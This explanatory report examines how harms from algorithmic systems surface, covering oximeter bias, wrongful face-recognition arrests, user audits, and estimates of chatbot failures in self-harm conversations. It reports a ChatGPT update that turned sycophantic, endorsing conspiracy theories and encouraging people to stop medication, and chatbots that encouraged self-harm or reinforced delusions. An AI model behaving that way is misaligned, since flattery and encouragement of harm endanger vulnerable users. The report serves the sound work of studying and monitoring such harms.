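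In 2020, the MIT anthropologist Amy Moran-Thomas bought an oximeter because her husband had symptoms of COVID-19. She looked into how the devices work and wrote about their racial bias in the magazine Boston Review that August. Doctors at the University of Michigan read the article, checked their hospital's records and published the results that December in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding, Dickson and colleagues, 2020). The check took about four months and came thirty years after the first warning.

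The doctors paired each oximeter reading with a blood test taken from the same patient within ten minutes. They then counted how often the blood test showed less than 88% when the oximeter showed between 92% and 96%, which seems safe.

| Patients | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan, 2020 | 11.7% | 3.6% |
| Intensive care in 178 hospitals, 2014–2015 | 17.0% | 6.2% |

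Pulse oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen about three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. This comparison covers only patients whose doctors ordered a blood test, and a doctor who trusts a reassuring reading may not order one. The rates could therefore be quite different among all patients who wear an oximeter, and the records can't show how they differ.

The error also affected treatment. Fawzy, Wu and colleagues (2022) found that doctors were slower to recognise that Black and Hispanic COVID-19 patients qualified for certain treatments. In February 2021, the FDA warned the public about the limitations of oximeters, and in January 2025 it proposed that manufacturers test them on at least 150 people with a range of skin tones.

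### Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches

Police use face recognition software to compare a picture of a suspect, often from a security camera, with a database of photographs. The software returns a list of the most similar faces. If the suspect is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to someone else.

In August 2024, police arrested Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, after a false facial recognition match. They accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, a city more than 300 miles from his home that he had never visited. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents him, counted him among 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested in the US because of false facial recognition (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition*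 (2026)).

At least one case not on the ACLU's list has since become public, which brings the count to at least 16. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a Jacksonville man under the name "Nick", who may be a seventeenth case or may already be on the list under his real name.

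Counts of wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition vary by source. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine documented cases as of March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler named 14 people, most of them Black, in *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*. The OECD's monitor combined eight arrests into one entry, *AI Facial Recognition Error Leads to Wrongful Arrests in the US* (2025).

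Criminal courts can miss these mistakes because defendants can't challenge a face recognition match they don't know about, and police often left the match out of their reports. Prosecutors have to disclose evidence that would help the defence, but US courts disagree about whether this duty covers face recognition. The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024) draws on six months of records requests to more than 100 police departments. Thirty departments provided reports and warrants covering more than 1,000 cases. Some officers had written that they identified a suspect "through investigative means". One Florida department told its officers not to document the match.

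In Miami, the reporters compared the police's log of searches with court records. The police had run 2,500 searches in four years, and the investigations led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions. Only about one in 16 of the people arrested had learned that the police used the software, though a few more may have known, because the reporters couldn't contact everyone. The county's chief public defender didn't know how many of his clients were involved until the newspaper gave him a list.

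Some police officers may also not know that software identified a suspect. A bank investigator sent a picture of a woman who had committed fraud in Maryland to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a search that returned Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. The investigator mentioned the software to police in one county but told police in two others only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Williams spent six months in jail in 2021, and her case did not become public until April 2026.

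The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) explains that witnesses often failed to catch the error because of how police arrange photo line-ups. Officers place the suspect's picture among "fillers", innocent people chosen because they resemble the suspect. But the software picked the suspect because he resembles the culprit, so he will usually look more like the culprit than the fillers do. Even a witness who remembers the culprit's face perfectly may therefore choose the suspect. Police then believe they have two independent pieces of evidence, when the witness's choice mostly repeats the software's match. In more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked out the wrong person in this way.

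The ACLU's list is a poor guide to where the errors happen. Detroit has three known wrongful arrests, although its police never ran more than 136 searches in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Miami police ran 2,500 searches in four years, and nobody on the list is from Miami. Miami police may have been more careful, or people they wrongly arrested may never have learned that the software was used. Prosecutors would not commit to reviewing the 186 cases.

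Publicity has changed some rules. Miami police and prosecutors promised clearer disclosure after the newspaper showed them its findings. In a lawsuit settlement, Detroit police agreed not to seek an arrest warrant based only on a match followed by a line-up. Indiana has passed a similar law. In November 2026, a federal judge let Osorio's lawsuit proceed and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI" (ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026)).

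### What each method needs

Both medical studies used record linkage, matching entries about the same person or event in separate sets of records. The Washington Post did the same when it compared search logs with court files.

| System's own record | Record it was compared with | What the comparison revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Health-risk scores | Diagnoses and laboratory results | Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score |
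| Oximeter readings | Blood tests | The device missed low oxygen more often in Black patients |
| Miami's face recognition searches | Court files | Few defendants knew about the software |

The second record has to measure something other than the system's own measure, such as illness instead of costs. It also has to be accurate for every group. Patients with poor access to doctors may have undiagnosed illnesses, so comparing scores with diagnoses could understate how much sicker the Black patients were.

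Freedom-of-information requests can supply records when the operator is a public body, but they depend on its cooperation. Fewer than a third of the police departments that The Washington Post approached provided case files, and the 30 that did may have been those with the least to hide. Private companies generally don't have to answer such requests, and a request can't recover a match that an officer never wrote down.

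A lawsuit can force people to answer questions under oath. In Reno, Nevada, a detective concluded that a fellow officer had wrongly jailed Jason Killinger after a casino's software misidentified him. She testified that she was ordered not to write a report about it, according to news coverage collected by the AI Incident Database. Her account became public through Killinger's civil rights lawsuit.

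But somebody has to be willing and able to sue, and many criminal cases end before anyone answers questions about the software. Francisco Arteaga spent four years in jail awaiting trial for a robbery in New Jersey. In 2023, an appeals court ruled that he was entitled to information about the software search that had identified him. The New York police, who had run the search, refused to provide the information, and prosecutors reduced the charges. Arteaga maintains his innocence but pleaded guilty so that he could return to his children, and he never learned how the software had found him.

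Comparing experiences takes the fewest resources of any method, but people need some way to meet. The Eindhoven parents shared a childminding agency and later a lawyer. The patients whom the health-care algorithm overlooked had nothing to bring them together. Lawyers, unions and advice charities can notice a pattern among clients who have never met. When people don't yet know they have been harmed, someone has to examine the records.

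### Audits by ordinary users

People can also investigate the systems they use. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021), Shen and colleagues introduced the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for users noticing a problem during ordinary use, trying to understand it and testing their explanations, often together. They argue that users can find faults that organised audits miss, even if they don't know how the algorithm works.

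In September 2020, Twitter users noticed that the site's automatic photo cropping seemed to favour white faces over Black ones. They posted long images with a face at each end to see which one the software kept. Twitter later ran its own tests and found a difference from equal treatment of 4 percentage points in favour of white people and 8 points in favour of women over men. The users were right about the direction of the bias, but the most striking examples spread furthest and made it look much larger than it was. Twitter stopped cropping most photos automatically in 2021.

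Users may know things that a company's testers don't. A user may recognise an insult specific to her culture, or a wrong answer about her own job. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes research into why users are often so effective at finding such problems, and early attempts to use their abilities.

By 2026, such work still consisted mainly of small case studies, according to Dai, Raji and colleagues. They propose aggregated individual reporting because researchers have struggled to combine users' comments and to get anyone to act on them. Companies run "bug bounties", which pay people for finding faults, but usually treat each report as a separate repair. Tests before release tend to involve a selected group rather than everyone the system will affect.

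Public posts can reveal trends that nobody set out to report. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the increase almost as it happened. The posts could not show how common such use was among people who never post, or whether the new model caused the growth.

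User audits also depend on users being able to repeat a test with different inputs. Twitter users could post as many pictures as they liked and see each result immediately, but a Dutch parent could not submit a second application with another nationality to see whether the authority treated it differently.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot excessively flattering and agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. Users posted conversations in which it endorsed conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after releasing it.

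OpenAI already had channels that might have caught the problem. By its own account, some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company went ahead because its automated tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. It had also begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are a poor way to detect a chatbot that pleases people too much, and it thought this training might have encouraged the flattery.

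Complaints on social media were unusually effective here. The fault affected people whatever they used ChatGPT for, so thousands of strangers could recognise it in each other's posts. A single screenshot could demonstrate it, and many screenshots were funny or alarming enough to share. Some users invented absurd questions to provoke the most ridiculous praise. Their posts helped spread the news, but nobody could use them to estimate how often the chatbot gave dangerous advice in ordinary conversations.

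A fault that affects few people may attract little attention. If one in 10,000 people who encounter a fault post about it, a fault that reaches 100 million people will produce 10,000 posts, while one that reaches 50,000 speakers of a small language will produce about five. Those five may be in a language that nobody at the company reads.

### What case histories cannot show

Only harms that have come to light can be documented, so the known cases cannot show how many remain hidden. Shen and colleagues' account of user audits has the same limitation because it covers cases selected when they were already high-profile, as Dai, Raji and colleagues point out.

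Collecting successes also can't show which method works best. Suppose journalists look into 500 suspected harms and expose 10, while auditors examine 20 systems and expose harm in 5. A collection of case histories would contain twice as many discoveries by journalists as by auditors, even though the journalists succeeded 2% of the time and the auditors 25%. To compare the methods, a researcher would need records of the searches that found nothing, which people seldom publish.

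Even the time a harm takes to become public is hard to estimate from known cases. The ACLU's complaint, filed in July 2026, gives both the arrest date and the date of the first public report for 12 of the 15 wrongful arrests.

| Year of arrest | Cases | Months until first public report |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2020 | 3 | 5, 12, 22 |
| 2021–2022 | 4 | 2, 11, 41, 58 |
| 2023–2024 | 2 | 6, 15 |
| 2025 | 3 | 4, 6, 8 |

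The median delay is nine and a half months, but the true median is probably longer because the table omits cases that have not yet become public, and some never will. An arrest from 2025 could appear only if it became public within about 18 months, which may partly explain why that year's arrests seem to have come to light especially quickly. If another person arrested in 2025 waits as long as Kimberlee Williams did, that case will emerge in 2030.

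Case histories can still show that a channel failed, because one missed harm disproves the claim that it catches every harm of that kind. They can also show why it failed. If police in one city leave face recognition out of their reports, defendants there cannot challenge it, and the same is true in any other city where police do this, even if nobody has found a wrongful arrest there yet.

In Miami, about 174 of the 186 people arrested apparently never knew there had been a match, so they could not have complained about it. Officials therefore can't conclude that false matches are rare just because few defendants complain about them.

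## One harm measured through several sources

Counting complaints in Miami would have given a very different impression of face recognition from reading the police's search log. In their case study of chatbots and self-harm, Mengesha and colleagues found an even wider gap between the incident databases, which had a few US cases a year, and their own estimate of millions of harmful conversations.

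### Defining the question

Before counting anything, Mengesha and colleagues write a question with four parts: the subject (who or what is at risk), the opportunity (what exposes the subject to harm), the risk event (the harm to count) and the timeframe. In the self-harm study, the subjects are conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity is a user seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The risk event is the chatbot encouraging either one or failing to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year.

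An analyst who cared about teenagers could instead study conversations with users aged 13–17. She would then need to know users' ages, which the original question does not require.

The next step is to estimate the harm and the exposure separately for two periods and to grade each estimate by its evidence.

| Tier | Where the figure comes from | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An authoritative source gives it directly | Driverless car crashes, which US companies must report |
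| 2 | The analyst combines partial sources | Harmful chatbot conversations |
| 3 | Experts suggest a plausible range | Wrongful arrests after face recognition matches (experts have yet to be asked) |
| 4 | The analyst gives no estimate | Any harm for which the experts' range spans more than a factor of 100 |

The verdict depends on two estimates, one of how exposure has changed and one of how harm per unit of exposure has changed, and it is only as trustworthy as the weaker of the two.

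| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per exposure rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per exposure falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If either trend is too flat or too uncertain, the harm is "unclassifiable". Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent action on escalating harms, targeted protection for concentrating ones and continued monitoring of mitigating ones. Driverless car crashes are a mitigating harm. Companies reported 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but the cars drove more than three times as many miles, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9 to about 5.

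### What each source counted

| Source | 2024 | 2025 | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | Matching entries |
| OECD monitor, before cleaning | 8 | 77 | Matching entries |
| OECD monitor, after cleaning | 1 | 3 | Individual cases |
| Estimate from company figures | 2.4 million | 4 million | Harmful conversations |
| Estimate from company figures | 4 million | 12 million | Conversations at risk |

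Both of the AI Incident Database's entries for 2024 were about suicides. Of the 12 for 2025, only six were about individuals, while three were about safety tests and three were general stories. The software that searched the database also estimated how many instances of harm each entry covered. Its total rose from 2 for 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two of the general stories, one of them about OpenAI's statistics on suicidal users.

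The search software is also designed not to report a trend when either year has fewer than three matching entries, so the database alone could not show whether the harm was growing. A search about a smaller group, such as teenagers who speak Navajo, would almost always find too few entries to report a trend.

Two more recent OECD entries show why the count needed cleaning, since simply counting entries would give each of them the same weight as a death. *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026) covers research on nearly 400,000 messages from 19 users. *AI Chatbots Found to Reinforce Delusions and Encourage Harmful Behavior* (2026) covers a test of five chatbots in simulated conversations, so it had no victims.

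The company-based estimate is roughly 300,000 to 2.4 million times the counts from the AI Incident Database and the cleaned OECD cases, mainly because it counts a different event. A harmful conversation usually becomes a news story only if the user comes to serious harm, someone finds the conversation and a journalist hears about it. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. While she was alive, nobody else outside OpenAI could have reported those conversations because they didn't know about them.

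The news count for 2025 may also rise, because lawsuits may reveal earlier cases. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had combined several lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health into one California proceeding, and that lawyers planned to file more.

### From 0.15% to 4 million conversations

Mengesha and colleagues built their estimate in three steps:

1. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and 850 million in December 2025, of whom about 18% were in the US. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of chatbot web traffic, which fell from about 75% to 60%, gives the weekly US users of all chatbots: 34 million at the start and 243 million at the end.
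2. Applying OpenAI's 0.15% (the share of weekly users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning) to every week gives the 4 million and 12 million conversations at risk.
3. From OpenAI's test results, they inferred that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. This gives the 2.4 million and 4 million harmful conversations.

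The first step probably counts too many people. Its 243 million users would be about 70% of Americans of all ages, and it double-counts anyone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini.

The second step counts weeks of distress, not people, so the 12 million could be anything from about 230,000 people in distress all year to 12 million people in distress for one week each. It also leaves out people who only hint at their distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in role plays designed by clinicians, leading chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers about suicide but struggled when the risk was subtle or emerged slowly.

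The third step is the weakest. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to produce bad responses, and warned that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. Rates also vary greatly between tests. The table compares results from OpenAI's post, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and a similar post by Anthropic.

| Test | Failures, older model | Failures, newer model |
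|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, difficult self-harm conversations | 23% | 9% |
| OpenAI, self-harm intent | 13% | 7% |
| OpenAI, self-harm instructions | 20% | 11% |
| Anthropic, single messages with clear risk | 3% | 1% |
| Anthropic, longer conversations | 44% | 14% |
| Anthropic, continuing real conversations begun by older models | 64% | 9% |

(OpenAI's models are the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5. Anthropic's are Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5.)

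Companies also disagree about what counts as a failure. Partnership on AI (2026), a group that develops guidance for the industry, says companies have not agreed on how to identify suicidal thoughts or what response is appropriate. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reports on research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to direct users to help. One company might count such a response as a failure and another might not. Even the clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed only 71–77% of the time.

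These problems make the 2.4 million and 4 million unreliable as totals, but they affect the comparison between years less. If the true failure rate were a tenth of the assumed rate in both years, there would have been 240,000 and 400,000 harmful conversations, and the total would still have grown about 1.7-fold. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to totals for this reason. The newer model also did better in every row of the table, which is consistent with the 65% fall in poor responses that OpenAI estimated for real traffic.

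However, the same assumptions imply that harmful conversations peaked at about 650,000 in July 2025 and fell to about 130,000 in December, roughly the level of January 2024. An official who read only the annual figures would think the number was still rising.

### Applying one company's rates to every chatbot

The estimate assumes that users of other chatbots are in distress, and receive bad responses, as often as ChatGPT's users. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. In the test of five chatbots, Grok, GPT-4o and Gemini often reinforced delusions, while Claude and GPT-5.2 responded more safely. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) argues that the better models show that such failures are preventable. The research group Transluce found that Chinese models were less likely to direct users to real people for help, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*. Chatbots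 made for mental health care are not necessarily safer either. Scienceline's *Mental health chatbots struggle with suicide warning signs, study finds* (2026) describes a test of 29 chatbots, 24 of them made for mental health care, in which that group fell short.

Suppose ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the 12 million conversations in 2025 and failed in a third of them.

| Failure rate of other chatbots in 2025 | Harmful conversations | Overall failure rate |
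|---|---|---|
| 33%, the same as ChatGPT | 4.0 million | 33% |
| 60%, no better than in 2024 | 5.1 million | 42% |
| 100% | 6.7 million | 56% |

Even if other chatbots failed every time, the overall rate would be below the 60% estimated for 2024. The trend would reverse only if other chatbots had been far safer than ChatGPT in 2024 and far more dangerous a year later. The assumption therefore seems acceptable for judging whether the average rose or fell, but it could make the total wrong by millions.

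Mengesha and colleagues reached a verdict of "mitigating" with a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating". To calculate these weights, they allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of 2 and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, then drew thousands of random values roughly within those limits. In about four-fifths of the draws, harm per conversation fell. When the direction of a trend varies between draws, the method moves weight to "unclassifiable". The factors are rough guesses, and they describe uncertainty about the average, so the weights do not measure how likely it is that a particular group is doing worse.

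### A worsening group inside an improving average

In this invented example, the totals match the published estimates, but chatbots become more dangerous for teenagers.

| | 2024: at risk | 2024: harmful | 2025: at risk | 2025: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers | 0.2 million | 0.12 million (60%) | 0.6 million | 0.54 million (90%) |
| Everyone else | 3.8 million | 2.28 million (60%) | 11.4 million | 3.46 million (30%) |
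| Total | 4 million | 2.4 million (60%) | 12 million | 4 million (33%) |

The verdict on the total is "mitigating", which calls for continued monitoring. Teenagers' harmful conversations have increased four and a half times, so the verdict on them would be "escalating", which calls for urgent action.

Teenagers account for only 5% of the conversations, so the totals are compatible with any rate of bad responses to them, from 0% to 100%. The 2025 total would be the same if chatbots had responded badly to all of the teenagers and the rate for everyone else were about 30%, or if they had responded badly to none and the rate for everyone else were about 35%.

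Nobody has shown that this happened, but something like it is plausible. ChatGPT's share of users fell during the period, while Character.AI, a platform of chatbot personas, grew from 28 million to 45 million monthly users. Mengesha and colleagues note that such platforms are popular with teenagers and that their chatbots tend to agree with users. A safety update to ChatGPT does not protect someone using another company's chatbot. The teenagers most at risk may also be the most exposed. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) reports that nearly 3% of adolescents surveyed in England had turned to chatbots for mental health support, and that use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people.

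Most of the high-profile suicides in news reports involve teenagers, but this is weak evidence because journalists may be more likely to cover a teenager's death. Jiao and colleagues classified 69 of their 1,331 incidents involving children as self-harm, but nobody can calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many children talk to chatbots about self-harm.

An average can also improve while the worst cases become more serious, because a missing helpline number and months of encouragement can each count as one harmful conversation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on AI insurance, says that the most severe AI incidents seem to be getting worse, from invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025.

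### How the sources compare

| Source | Who can enter | Who cannot | Denominator | Group labels | Delay | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual reports | People who recognise a harm and dare to report it | People who don't know a system was used | Only from outside data | If the form asks | Days to months | Usually too low; campaigns can inflate it |
| Adverse-event reports | Patients whose harm someone links to a device | Patients whose results look normal | Rarely | Often missing | Weeks to months | Too low |
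| Incident databases | People whose cases reach the news | People no journalist hears about | None | Whatever the article mentions | Days to years | Too low; duplicates inflate it |
| Legally required reports | People whose harm meets the legal definition | People harmed in ways the law leaves out | Rarely | Rarely | Days or weeks after the company knows | Too low |
| Surveys | Anyone in the sample who remembers the harm | People the sample misses, and the dead | The sample | If the survey asks | Months | Too high for rare harms, too low for shameful ones |
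| Company monitoring | Users | People whom users judge with AI | Yes, though often unpublished | Few, often guessed | Hours for the company, months for outsiders | Either way |
| Transparency data | People whose posts a platform acted on | People hurt by posts it left up | User numbers, sometimes inflated | Almost none | Days to months | Too low for missed harm |
| Outside investigations | People in the records that investigators obtain | Groups nobody thinks to check | If the records are complete | If the records have them | Often years | Sound for the cases studied, unknown elsewhere |

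Most of these sources tend to undercount, so averaging them would not give a more accurate estimate. Combining two sources is useful when one supplies something the other lacks.

Surveys can correct complaint counts by estimating what share of victims complain. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggested that only about 4.8% of US victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Mengesha and colleagues used this to estimate that 62,000 complaints to the FBI in 2025 about a type of cryptocurrency scam associated with deepfakes represented around 1.24 million victims. If some groups complain less than others, though, multiplying every group's complaints by the same number won't correct for that difference. Random audits provide the same kind of correction as surveys when victims don't know that anything went wrong.

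A survey can also supplement company records with the user's age and what she did after the conversation. Neither source shows what happened to a user who died, so an analyst studying suicide needs death records as well.

Outside tests can measure a failure rate for a group when the company can supply only the number of conversations. Common Sense Media (2026) tested Claude with accounts posing as users aged 13 to 17, and found that it offered crisis resources and kept its position when testers pushed back. Anthropic requires users to be adults, so a teenager who lies about her age will usually appear in its records as an adult, but the test did not depend on those records.

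Other combinations add little because their sources miss the same people. Two databases built from news reports both miss harms that newspapers don't cover. Complaints, adverse-event reports and legally required reports all depend on somebody noticing a harm and connecting it with the system. A company's internal monitoring and its published figures often rely on the same classifier, so both will be wrong for a language that the classifier handles badly.

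### Finding the groups that every source misses

An oversight body can use the comparison table to decide where to look. The procedure has three steps:

1. List the affected groups, including people who never use the system and people who use it under a false age. Advice charities, teachers and interpreters can suggest groups that officials would overlook.
2. For each group, suppose that its rate of harm has risen tenfold, and ask which of the available figures would change enough for somebody to notice. If the answer is none, every source is silent about that group.
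3. Choose an active search for each of those groups, and decide who will carry it out and by when. Start with the groups for whom the harm would be most serious or the exposure is growing fastest.

For chatbots and self-harm, the result might look like this:

| Group | Why the sources are silent | Active search |
|---|---|---|
| Teenagers with adult accounts | Company records list them as adults | Tests with simulated teenagers, and confidential surveys in schools |
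| Speakers of a small language | Classifiers may miss their distress, and privacy rules hide small clusters | Fluent speakers review random conversations, including unflagged ones |
| Users of small companion apps | The companies publish no figures | Testers hold the same simulated conversations on every app |
| People who have died | They cannot complain or answer a survey | Coroners examine chat histories in a random sample of suicides, with the families' consent |

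Tests have to be repeated because companies keep changing their models. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that an update had improved safe responses by 50% in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm. If that means the share of safe responses rose by half, it was at most two-thirds before the update. But in October 2025, the company had estimated over 95% reliability on a different set of long conversations. An oversight body that relied on the October estimate would have had little reason to test again.

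A random sample is informative even if reviewers find no harm in it. Suppose they read 300 randomly chosen conversations in which speakers of one language sought help with suicidal thoughts, and find no harmful responses. The true rate is then very likely below 1%, by a rule of thumb that divides 3 by the sample size. If they find 90 harmful responses, the rate is about 30%, and the body can compare it with the rate for speakers of other languages.
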